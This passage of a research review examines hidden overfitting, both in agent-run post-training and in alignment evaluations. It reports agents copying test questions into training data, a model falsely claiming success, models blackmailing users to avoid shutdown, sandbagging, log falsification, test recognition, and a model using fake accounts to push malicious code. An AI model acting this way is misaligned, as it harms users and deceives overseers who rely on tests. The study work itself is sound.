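| Generated | 47.6 | 71.8 | 38.2 |
| Both | 48.7 | 72.9 | 37.3 |

Training on the old problems helped on new ones, and training on the generated problems helped more. The differences are small for tests of 80, 96 and 35 problems. The scores are also too high, because for each training set and test, the researchers report whichever checkpoint scored best on that same test. The three scores for one training set may even come from different checkpoints. This selection on test feedback inflates the gains over the untrained model, whose scores were not selected this way. The comparison between training sets is fairer, because the same selection applied to all of them.

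Difficulty could account for much of the benefit. The model already solved at least 404 of the 880 original problems on all five attempts, so it had little to learn from them. Any source of harder problems might have helped as much.

The last column of the table can be read in two ways. Compared with the original problems, the generated ones added 2.5 points on the first test, 1.0 on the second and 4.6 on the third, before rounding. The researchers see the third result as evidence that practising on problems the model made itself transfers to problems from another source. But that source was only partly different, because the same system produced both the practice problems and the test. A model that had learned patterns specific to that system's problems would also do best on this test. The third test was also harder for the untrained model, which may be why harder practice helped more there.

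*BenchEvolver* recommends using the same pipeline for evaluation and training, so that problems that expose a model's weaknesses become its next practice tasks. This finds useful training material efficiently, but developers then need a different test to tell whether the model has improved at programming in general or only at this kind of problem. All three tests in the experiment consist of contest-style questions, and none involves maintaining real software.

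### When targeted practice is worthwhile

The case for targeted training is that a team has to train its model on something, and a good benchmark carefully describes work that people want done. SWE-bench tasks, for example, come from real bugs that programmers had to fix. A model that practises fixing bugs should get better at it, and a higher score is then what the developer intended. On this view, a team that avoided tasks resembling the benchmark would be ignoring its best information about what users need. The Surge AI and Olmo results also show that such practice can raise scores on tests that weren't used to choose it.

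The opposing argument is that training built around a benchmark neglects what the benchmark leaves out. Coding benchmarks mostly use tasks that a program can grade, with a fixed description and a definite end. People who use coding agents also make vague requests, change their minds and have to maintain the code afterwards. Training time is limited, so a team that spends it on gradable tasks has less for these other needs, and the benchmark doesn't measure how well the model meets them. Developers may then see rapid progress even though their users notice little improvement.

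Both sides could accept the same calculation. Suppose 30% of users' requests resemble the benchmark, and a team can spend its budget on either targeted or broad practice. The point gains below are invented.

| Practice | Benchmark-like work (30%) | Other work (70%) | All work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, and the skills carry over | 12 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Targeted, and they do not | 12 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Broad | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

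Targeted practice is the better choice if it raises performance on other work by more than about 3.4 points. If the benchmark covered 60% of requests, targeted practice would be the better choice even with no improvement on other work. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the real work the benchmark represents and how much of the gain spreads to the rest.

The experiments give some evidence on the second quantity. Coding practice carried over to newer coding benchmarks, and customer support practice carried over to other tasks with tools, but instruction-following practice on its own made chat answers worse. In every case, though, the researchers measured the "other work" with another benchmark, usually one with explicit instructions and an automatic grader. The first quantity depends on a developer's users, and none of these papers estimates it. In the invented example, targeted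 practice gains 12 points on the benchmark whether or not the skills carry over, so a team that compares recipes by that score would choose it either way.

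## What changes when AI agents make the choices?

AI agents can now do nearly all the work of the invented bug-fixing team. They write environments, select data, launch training runs, read the results and decide what to try next. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had a language model propose 1,000 machine learning topics, find public datasets for them, and write starter code and a grader for each task. After automatic debugging, 555 tasks ran from start to finish, and the process needed no human supervision. The debugging checked only that a task ran and returned a score, not that it was worth solving. Cai and colleagues built the tasks to run in MLGym, the software behind one of the benchmarks they later used to test their trained models.

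Agents also make it easier to check benchmark scores often. The invented team trained 21 models. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which four agents ran 500 jobs and requested 255 full benchmark evaluations in 104 hours, at a cost of about $12,000. Using agents could increase hidden overfitting, because they make more choices based on scores. It could also reduce it, because software can record every choice an agent makes and block its access to the final test.

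### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small base model, a target benchmark, one GPU and ten hours. It paired four base models with seven benchmarks. The agents could use any data and method, and could run the evaluation script, which scored their model on the target benchmark, as often as they liked. The rules forbade them to train on test questions, change the script or submit a different model, but allowed them to make choices based on test scores.

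In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a test of short Python functions. It wrote a filter to remove training examples that contained the benchmark's function names. The first model it finished scored 28.7% on 150 of the benchmark's problems. Opus 4.5 trained again on more data, reached 37.3% on 150 problems, and submitted that model. On average, Opus 4.6 wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script per task.

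The best agent raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the developers' post-trained versions of the same models scored 51.1%. The later ICML version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9% for the best agent. Much of the gain probably came from learning the answer format. The base models already scored 18.1% when their prompts included a few worked examples, and Rank and colleagues expect that teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers could raise its score to around 30%.

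Agents did best on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on the function-calling benchmark BFCL, while Google's own version scored 67%. But the agent trained its model only for this benchmark, whereas Google's is a general-purpose model. The researchers scored each model only on its target, so the result doesn't show whether the agent's model is better at calling functions outside BFCL.

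A judge model also examined each run's code for contamination. It raised 23 flags among the agents added in a later round of tests, 12 of them for Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent. Some agents had copied test questions into their training data. In a subtler case, Opus 4.6 looked up the numbers of the BFCL questions its model had failed and generated training data for those kinds of failure. Kimi K2.5 read the files of HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and wrote training data to match its themes and scoring criteria.

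Rank and colleagues count both of these as contamination, but their instructions to the judge allow an agent to view the test questions and train on similar, non-overlapping data. A human engineer who reads failed attempts and commissions similar tasks does much the same thing more slowly.

People who build agents have since tried to raise scores on the benchmark. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) names several systems that improve on its scores, including DataMaster, AutoTrainess and ANDES. *TrainExplorer* (2026) adds another, tested on the same 28 pairings of model and benchmark. Selection can therefore happen at two levels. The agents choose recipes by their scores on the seven benchmarks, and researchers can choose between agent designs by the average of those scores.

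### EnvOpt

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOpt*, kept part of each benchmark from the agent. They split three tests of tool use into public and private parts: τ²-Bench (customer service), BFCL-v4 (function calls over several turns) and AppWorld (everyday apps). For τ²-Bench, each part had 139 tasks. The agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, built environments for a small Qwen3 model over ten rounds. Each round t followed the same loop:

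Dₜ = DataAgent(Cₜ)

(πₜ₊₁, Fₜ) = TrainEval(πₜ, Dₜ)

Cₜ₊₁ = UpdateContext(Cₜ, Dₜ, Fₜ).

Here C is everything the agent knows so far, D is the set of training tasks with their environments and graders, π is the model being trained, and F is the feedback from training and testing.

The agent first reads the model's attempts at the public tasks and lists what went wrong. It then plans new environments or revises old ones, and helper agents write the simulated software, the tasks and the graders. A separate agent reviews each environment up to three times. A fixed service trains the model on about 96 tasks and scores it on the public part of the benchmark. Finally, the agent compares the training rewards and public results with what it expected, then decides which environments to keep, change or pause, and how difficult to make the next tasks.

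The agent can't alter the training algorithm or the evaluation, and it never sees the private tasks or any score on them. The table shows average scores on the private tasks after the last round. For the "fixed" column, an agent wrote 1,000 tasks and never revised them. For the "plain loop" column, Codex received the same kinds of feedback but didn't have EnvOpt's procedures for analysing it and reviewing environments.

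| Size of model | Untrained | Fixed | Plain loop | EnvOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 22.1 | 22.1 | 20.3 | 38.3 |
| 8 billion | 28.6 | 32.2 | 21.6 | 36.0 |
| 30 billion | 32.2 | 34.7 | 31.0 | 38.5 |

The plain loop left every model worse on average than it was without training, so access to benchmark feedback doesn't guarantee even a narrow improvement. Some of the loop's graders were faulty. In one environment, a model that falsely claimed to have delivered some audio files earned the same full reward as one that admitted the attempt had failed, because the grader checked only whether the files were eventually delivered.

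EnvOpt's private scores show that its gains did not depend on the particular public tasks. They can't rule out overfitting to the benchmarks themselves, because the private τ²-Bench tasks cover the same airline, retail and telecom work in the same proportions as the public ones. Huang and colleagues therefore also trained a single model for all three benchmarks and tested it on ACEBench and API-Bank, from which the agent had received no feedback.

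| Size of model | Average gain, private parts | Gain on ACEBench | Gain on API-Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 7.6 | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| 8 billion | 6.6 | 4.2 | 1.1 |

They conclude that the agent does not simply fit the benchmarks it got feedback from. All four gains on the new benchmarks are positive, but they average only about 40% of the gains on the private portions. Some of the improvement may have been specific to the three target benchmarks, or the two new ones may have been harder to improve on. It would be easier to separate these explanations if a model trained on fixed environments were also scored on the two new benchmarks.

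### Athanor

The Athanor campaign used an unseen suite that the agents did not know existed. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight GPUs, had the sole goal of raising the score of Qwen3-4B-Base on a development suite of six tasks. They could use public data and their own models' outputs but no stronger model as a teacher. Before the campaign began, the researchers removed 40,113 rows of available data that overlapped with questions in either suite.

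The evaluation software ran where the agents could not access it. It returned every development score and scored answer, so the agents could study individual failures. The rule, set in advance, was to select the submitted model with the best development score. The researchers ran the unseen suite only after this selection. Each task in that suite tests the same ability as a task in the development suite but uses different material.

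The team raised the development score from 15.9 to 67.3 and the unseen score from 9.2 to 48.2. Instruct-2507, the Qwen developers' own post-trained version, scored 66.5 and 47.9. The table shows the agents' lead over Instruct-2507 in points. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores.

| Ability | Development task | Unseen task | Lead, development | Lead, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2025 contests, mostly early in the year | contests from November 2025 on | −5.8 | −9.2 |
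| Logic | half of ZebraLogic | the other half | −16.5 | −15.2 |
| Code | LiveCodeBench, 2024 | LiveCodeBench, 2025 | +6.0 | +4.3 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | +6.3 | +6.8 |
| Instruction following | IFEval | IFBench | +1.1 | +7.3 |
| Multi-step action | ALFWorld, four task types | ALFWorld, two other types | +13.8 | +7.9 |
| Average | | | +0.8 | +0.3 |

If the agents had mainly fitted the development suite, their average lead should have fallen sharply on the unseen suite. It fell by half a point, which is well within chance. This is good evidence against severe hidden overfitting. But the Qwen developers may also have monitored benchmarks such as IFEval and MMLU-Pro, and equal overfitting in both models would not change the lead.

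The unseen suite was also closer to training than "unseen" suggests. IFBench is a public benchmark, so hiding it from the agents didn't hide it from the people who prepared their data. Some of the agents' fine-tuning data came from Dolci, the post-training collection of Olmo 3, and Olmo 3's training covered the kinds of instructions in IFBench. This may help explain why the agents' lead was larger on IFBench than on IFEval.

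ALFWorld had a large effect on the averages. The agents trained their model on expert solutions to ALFWorld tasks, and the skill partly carried over to the two new task types. Without ALFWorld, the agents' model would trail Instruct-2507 by 3.7 points on the development suite and 4.2 on the unseen suite under the campaign's original scoring rules. Both suites cover the same six abilities, so comparing them can't show whether training damaged any other ability.

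Researchers still have degrees of freedom when a test is protected from agents. Under the original rules, the agents' model was slightly behind on both suites, scoring 66.1 against 66.4 on the development suite and 46.7 against 48.0 on the unseen one. Those rules cut off many answers from two other Qwen models that reason at length, so after the campaign Zhou and colleagues measured every model again with a higher limit, and the agents' model came out slightly ahead on both suites. All four differences are small enough to be chance. The paper reports both sets of figures, but its abstract gives only the later ones.

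The records also allow a direct measurement of the winner's curse. The agents noticed that their best scores tended to be lucky, so they evaluated 23 leading candidates again. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The difference averaged 0.4 points and never exceeded 1.1. These repeats used the same questions, so they don't measure luck in the choice of questions.

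### AutoResearchExam

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, from September 2026, measures visible and hidden progress separately on 29 machine learning tasks, ranging from classifying birds to speeding up a language model. An agent has 24 hours and can submit unlimited solutions. After each submission, it sees a validation score and the time remaining. Whenever a solution sets a validation record, the system also scores it on a hidden test, but the agent never sees that result.

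Because the tasks use different units, Bespoke Labs converts scores to a common scale, on which a trivial solution gets 0 and a strong reference solution typically gets 0.5. It then averages over time:

AUARC = Σ rᵢΔtᵢ / T,

where rᵢ is the score of the best solution so far, Δtᵢ is how long it remained the best, and T is the length of the run. With V as a model's average on validation data and H as its average on hidden tests, the relative gap is

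(V − H) / max(|V|, |H|).

If V is 0.60 and H is 0.54, for example, the gap is 10%. Bespoke Labs calculates the gap for each model but warns, "The gap alone does not prove overfitting." The hidden test may be harder. A gap that widened with each new record would be stronger evidence. In one run where the task was to speed up a language model, Claude Fable 5.1 improved its validation score with a solution that did worse on the hidden test than an earlier one.

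Models that submitted more often had slightly lower hidden scores, with a correlation of −0.26. With only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.5. The comparison also mixes the effect of submitting often with differences in ability, since a weaker model may need more attempts. Testing whether submissions cause overfitting would require varying how often the same model submits and comparing the gaps.

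The number of submissions also undercounts an agent's choices. Bespoke Labs had a language model read 200 rounds of work per agent and count the rounds in which the agent only adjusted an existing method's settings. These made up 55.5% of rounds for GPT-5.6 Sol, 27.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.0% for Fable 5.1. Part of the difference may arise because Fable and Opus sometimes compared several variants on their own validation data before submitting one, while Sol appears to have tuned mostly by submitting.

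*AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a benchmark of Kaggle contests, in which agents won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often when the researchers picked the final submission by its hidden test score instead of its validation score. The paper attributes the gap to agents gaming or miscalculating their own scores, and to the use of one validation set both to guide the search and to pick the final submission. But picking by test score also favors submissions that were lucky on the test, so the loss in medal rate from picking by validation score is smaller than these figures.

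*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests another cause. When several agents work separately, each may set aside different validation data, and a harness that compares their scores will tend to favour the agent with the easiest data. If this is right, the loss should grow with the number of validation methods, not the number of submissions. The paper does not test this prediction.

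### More choices or better control?

Running many more evaluations adds only modestly to the problem, because the luck in the best score grows slowly with the number of candidates. If recipes were equally good and their errors independent, luck would raise the best score among the 174 checkpoints that Athanor's agents evaluated by less than 1.5 times as much as it would raise the best among the invented team's 21. The agents' recipes were also similar. Within an hour, all four agents had chosen the same collection of reasoning examples, which supplied 76–87% of the public data in their first mixtures. They used 27 of the 447 available datasets. This similarity leaves fewer ways to overfit, but it also means one bad early choice can affect every model.

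What the agents can see seems to matter more. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two agents worked on the same speech data under the same instructions. One limited itself to general solutions even when this lowered its score, while the other memorised the rows that determined its score. The memorising stopped after the researchers added a paragraph telling the agents about a held-out set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* also gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise their score by any means. The validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

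The same kind of agent performed well on eight datasets when it had ordinary instructions and no access to the validation data. It did as well when it saw only whether each model beat the previous best as when it saw full scores. A new agent could mostly reproduce the results from a 32-token description, which is too short to contain many quirks of the validation set. Similarly, in *AutoResearchExam*, a one-sentence hint drawn from earlier runs gave Claude Opus 5 about 70% of the improvement on the hidden tests that it otherwise made during a full run.

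These reassuring results come from favourable conditions. The validation sets in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* had at least 5,000 examples, and the training data was fixed, so an agent could not obtain more data like the test's. For up to 50 submissions and seven improvements, the paper guarantees that scores on 5,000 examples are within 4.7 points of their true values. For a 500-task benchmark, the same formula gives a margin of about 15 points.

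Developers can also limit how much feedback they give, which is easier with agents than with colleagues who can look at a public benchmark whenever they like. In *AutoMark* (2026), an agent searching for ways to watermark text had 11 submissions and used ten of them on one scheme and its variants. With one submission left, the agents that followed it tried 15 new schemes on their own data before choosing what to submit. The limit encouraged variety, but it also meant that agents made most of their choices in their own tests, which a count of submissions would leave out.

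Complete records help with this, but they are hard to keep. Athanor's logs trace every checkpoint back to the base model and show exactly how often the agents consulted the development suite. But a later search for leaked test questions could fully check only 61 of the 108 datasets behind the submitted model. Thirty had been lost with the machines' local disks, and 17 were too large or too slow to scan.

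The set-up seems to matter more than whether an agent or a person makes the choices. PostTrainBench let agents query the test that determined their final score, and some built training data around its individual questions. In Athanor, agents could query the development suite but not the final test, and most of the improvement carried over to the final test. The two experiments also used different agents, budgets and goals, so the contrast is only suggestive. Nobody has yet given human engineers and agents the same base model, budget and development suite, and compared how much of each group's gain carries over to an unseen suite.

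## Can safety evaluations be overfitted in the same way?

Developers test a model's behaviour as well as its ability. In an alignment evaluation, they put the model in a situation where it could deceive its users, sabotage their work or break a rule, and count how often it does. They know these tests when they design environments, so their design choices can overfit to them, just as they can to a coding benchmark. The consequences may be worse, because a developer that wrongly trusts a model may give it access to real systems.

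Good behaviour is also easier to fake than ability. A model that would deceive its users can pass an honesty test by recognising the test and answering honestly until it ends, whereas a model that can't fix a bug gains little from recognising which benchmark the bug came from.

### From a failed test to a new environment

In 2025, researchers reported that models from several companies would blackmail a user in simulations to avoid being shut down. Suppose a developer finds that its next model blackmails the user in 40% of such scenarios. The developer writes 500 new stories in which an assistant is about to be replaced, varies the companies and characters, adds a grader that penalises threats, and trains the model again. The blackmail rate falls to 1%. The training data contains no scenario from the published test, so an audit for overlap between the two would not detect a problem.

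The model may have become less willing to harm people to get its way, or it may have learned to behave well only in stories about shutdown. The developer can tell these apart by testing the old and new versions on scenarios with a different plot. If the old version helped users commit fraud in 30% of fraud scenarios and the new one does so in 5%, the change is fairly general. If the new figure is 29%, the change is confined to shutdown scenarios.

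Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), who include some of the blackmail researchers, have since described four other failures in simulations, in which frontier models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later results, and coached whistleblowers. So a year of work after the blackmail results had not stopped models from misbehaving in new situations. But these are case studies, and researchers look for scenarios that produce failures. Measuring overfitting would require scoring older and newer models on both the old and new scenarios.

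OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) mentions that misbehaviour caught in deployment is "converted into evaluations and subject to hill climbing", which means making changes and keeping those that improve the score. Schoen and Nitishinskaya worry that this could favour models that misbehave only when nobody is monitoring them, since those incidents never become tests.

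### Training against a test and screening by it

Developers can use an alignment test as part of training, or they can save it for finished models and reject those that fail. MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), a post discussed on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, argues that these two uses have very different effects. In its hypothetical example, a developer has a list of training ideas, only 10% of which produce an aligned model. The developer's test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model's parameters is enough to make the model pass.

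If the developer penalises the model during training for failing the test, training will probably find that small change. Almost every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned remains about 10%. If the developer instead tests each finished model, discards it if it fails and tries another idea at random, the chance is

P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

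Only 18% of models pass, so the developer would have to train five or six on average to get one.

MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, using the translation of one sentence as the test. Stopping strangers and asking them to translate it will probably turn up a French speaker, but announcing the sentence and the prize on a poster will attract people who have looked up the translation.

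The 50% figure depends on developers choosing ideas at random. MacDermott concedes that they usually let earlier scores guide their next idea, aim for the highest score, and can overfit as a result, but considers this a much smaller problem in practice than training on the test. The Kaggle studies support that view for large tests with fixed training data. Reading failed transcripts and writing new training scenarios about them falls between letting scores guide ideas and training on the test, because the test items never enter training but the new scenarios are designed to correct failures on them.

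One commenter pointed out that the ideas on the list may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that 20% of them work or that none do. The average is still 10%, and a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a passing model either way. That model has a 69% chance of being aligned if 20% of the ideas work and no chance if none do, so the overall chance is 35%, not 50%. A pass after many failures also deserves less confidence than an early one, because the failures make it more likely that none of the ideas work.

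*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, rejects the sharp division between training and testing. Ordinary training objectives already include many imperfect measures of alignment, and the reply argues that some measures are better used for training and others better held out. It agrees that the held-out measures determine how well a developer can measure alignment afterwards, so the practical disagreement is about which measures to train on.

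### When a higher pass rate means less

Redesigning an environment can change both the number of misaligned models and their chance of passing. Let m be the share of candidate models that are misaligned, f the share of those that pass, and a the share of aligned models that pass. Then

misaligned share of passing models = mf / (mf + (1 − m)a).

Suppose half of 1,000 candidate models are misaligned, and 10% of the misaligned models and 95% of the aligned ones pass a safety evaluation. Then 50 misaligned and 475 aligned models pass, so 9.5% of the passing models are misaligned. The developer then redesigns its training environments around the failures. If this only teaches misaligned models to handle scenarios like those in the test, and half of them now pass, then 250 misaligned and 475 aligned models pass, and the misaligned share rises to 34%.

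| Effect of the redesign | Candidates misaligned | Misaligned candidates that pass | All candidates that pass | Passing models misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No redesign | 50% | 10% | 52.5% | 9.5% |
| Misaligned models learn to pass | 50% | 50% | 72.5% | 34% |
| More models are aligned | 26.5% | 10% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 25% | 50% | 83.8% | 15% |

The developer sees only the overall pass rate, which is the same in the second and third rows. But the redesign has made a passing model more than three times as likely to be misaligned in one case and less than half as likely in the other.

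In the last row, the redesign halves the number of misaligned candidates, yet a passing model is more likely to be misaligned than before. If half of misaligned models can pass, the redesign must reduce their share of candidates from a half to a sixth just to keep their share of passing models at 9.5%. A redesign can therefore make the average model safer while making the test less useful for deciding which model to release. A developer can allow for this if it knows the test has become weaker, but it will be too confident if it still assumes a 10% false pass rate.

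### Models that recognise tests

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3. This part was meant to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. They used the term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that the scenario doesn't mention, such as reasoning about whether a coding task has hidden tests.

During this stage, the share of alignment evaluation responses in which the model remarked that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training included no alignment environments. The share stayed at zero on capability evaluations. Earlier OpenAI research found that such remarks affected how often o3 misbehaved. A model can therefore become better at recognising alignment tests without anyone designing its training around them, and its passes could be misleading even if developers never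 looked at a test result.

Metagaming also increased in a scenario where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend. The model's incentives did affect it. In the Sandbagging QA scenario, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to answer questions badly on purpose. Its reasoning about being evaluated increased substantially over training in this version, but not in one where scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

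Schoen and Nitishinskaya also compared the model at the end of this stage with the version OpenAI released, which had been through alignment training. In Log Falsification, the model has a strong incentive to falsify records of values that exceed a limit.

| Scenario | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, released | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
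| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The model nearly stopped falsifying logs, but it underperformed on purpose about six times as often. A developer who tested only for log falsification would have reported a large improvement. We would expect these results if alignment training had covered situations like Log Falsification but not ones like Sandbagging QA. Other parts of training may also have changed the results, however, so this isn't a controlled test of transfer. For that, OpenAI would need to train copies of the same model with and without scenarios like Log Falsification, then compare them on Sandbagging QA.

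Even the improvement in the first scenario is ambiguous. The model may have learned to keep honest records for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. The researchers say they are still working on a way to tell which. The model also used odd words for oversight, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", which the researchers noticed only after reading many transcripts. A simple search for words like "test" would have missed some of this reasoning.

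They do not regard metagaming as harmful in itself. It occurred alongside both good and bad behaviour, and the model showed no sign of the openly malicious personality that some other training experiments have produced. It was also rare in real use, where monitors and human reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT responses. But if a model's good behaviour depends on thinking about grading, evaluations that prompt such thoughts far more often than real use does will make the model look better behaved than it is.

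Anthropic looks for awareness of testing in a model's internal activity as well as its words. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated behaviour audits, and a judge scored how strongly the readings linked this awareness to what the model did. The readings linked it to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card in which Anthropic published these results gives little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

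That objection is fair. A link between test awareness and a choice could mean that the model refused a harmful request because it suspected a test, or only that it mentioned the suspicion to the user. The increase from 32% to 43% also has several possible causes, such as a more perceptive model or training scenarios that more closely resembled the audits. To estimate how awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic could run the same model on the same scenarios with its awareness strengthened or suppressed.

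A recent incident shows how hard it can be to interpret an improvement. In a hacking exercise, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or to awareness of being evaluated.

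Repeating the exercise can't show which explanation is right, since both predict a good result. The small number of runs is also a limitation. If a new model did nothing wrong in 43 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 7% at the usual 95% confidence level, which is far too high for a model that runs millions of times.

### A failure built on purpose

Most of this evidence concerns models whose training outsiders can't inspect. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) instead built a small model that was meant to generalise badly.

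One experiment started with 375 multiple-choice science questions, each preceded by the label A or B, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model responded as each character about half the time.

Next, they applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. On the same questions labelled B, it fell from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always responded as Alice. Training had changed which character the model used without erasing its scientific knowledge. The researchers found the same pattern in three other base models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

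They explain this by treating the model π as a weighted mixture of fixed behaviours:

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y | x).

Here x is a task, y is a response, and the weights w add up to 1. In this analysis, reinforcement learning reduces the weight of any behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward on the training tasks, eventually to zero. If several behaviours tie for the maximum, the one with the greatest initial weight increases its lead over the others.

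In the blackmail example, one behaviour might be never to blackmail anyone, and another might be to blackmail people except in stories about shutdown. Both earn full reward on the developer's 500 new stories, so the reward can't favour either. Whichever was more common at the start will become more dominant. This could help the developer if pretraining and earlier fine-tuning have already made never blackmailing the more common behaviour.

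In another experiment, the researchers labelled tasks with years. Training on tasks labelled 2025 improved the model's performance on those tasks but left it underperforming on 2026 and 2027 tasks. Further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. Similarly, a developer that corrects each year's known failures could find that every round of training appears to succeed but doesn't prevent the next year's failures.

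The researchers constructed these demonstrations by first putting the bad behaviour into the model and giving the model an obvious label to react to, and they say the results may not closely resemble natural failures. The experiments show that training can improve behaviour in one setting while making it worse in another that differs only in a label, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens naturally.

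### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. This conclusion rests partly on the results of an alignment assessment, which overfitted tests would directly weaken. The other evidence comes from experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to produce misalignment, and an analysis of the training process. The report lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

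The evaluation organisation METR had already raised this concern in March, in its review of the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was, since evaluation awareness might have weakened the results.

METR returned to the subject in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

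Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. They did not test for overfitting, and a method can miss a risk for many other reasons. But their doubt is the one that matters for a developer's decision, because the developer learns little from a good result if the assessment would look much the same for a dangerous model as for a safe one.

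Arguing that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe avoids some of this problem, because such a model is safe whatever its intentions. But the argument must be reconsidered for each stronger model, and it relies on tests that a model could deliberately fail, as o3 sometimes did in Sandbagging QA.

In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Those evaluations were meant to measure hacking ability rather than alignment, so developers had less reason to prepare a model to behave well in them.

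### The case for training on known failures

A developer that discovers its model blackmails people has to address the behaviour, even if doing so makes a test less useful. Software engineers routinely write a new test for each bug they fix, and this isn't usually considered overfitting. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post about training on the judgements of systems that read a model's reasoning, argues that training against imperfect measures of good behaviour can help produce it. It cites as a hopeful sign that current models already seem fairly well aligned in some important ways.

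This reply is strong but limited. If the fall in log falsification from 95.2% to 0.7% carries over to real work, it prevents a great deal of harm, even if the model remains just as likely to sandbag. A narrow correction is worth having when the situation it covers is common. But treating the corrected test as evidence about everything else would be a mistake.

Developers can train on known failures and still have a meaningful test if they have more than one test. In the earlier example, half of the candidates are misaligned, and redesign has let half of those pass the original test. Suppose the developer also has a second test, not used in the redesign, which 10% of misaligned models and 95% of aligned ones pass. If the results of the two tests are independent within each group, only 5% of misaligned models pass both, and the misaligned share of the models that pass falls from 34% to about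 5%. The reduction is smaller if training on the first kind of scenario also helps misaligned models pass the second test. Researchers could measure this effect by training against one method of detecting misalignment and checking how well other methods detect the misbehaviour that remains.

A controlled experiment on transfer could provide strong support for the reply. Developers would train one copy of a model on scenarios built from known failures and another on an equal amount of unrelated material. They would then compare the two in situations with different plots, tools and temptations, written by people who had not seen the training scenarios. If the first copy behaved much better, that would show that the training had changed behaviour more generally, especially if the advantage remained when the models gave no sign of recognising a test. Lower rates of the same misbehaviour in real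 use would be even better evidence, provided monitors were good enough to catch it.

Outsiders seldom have the information to make such a comparison. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training "simply taught the models to game these benchmarks". Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence, in enough detail for other researchers to reach their own conclusions. For alignment training, that evidence would have to include the training scenarios and the test failures that prompted them.

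## How can a developer prevent or detect hidden overfitting?

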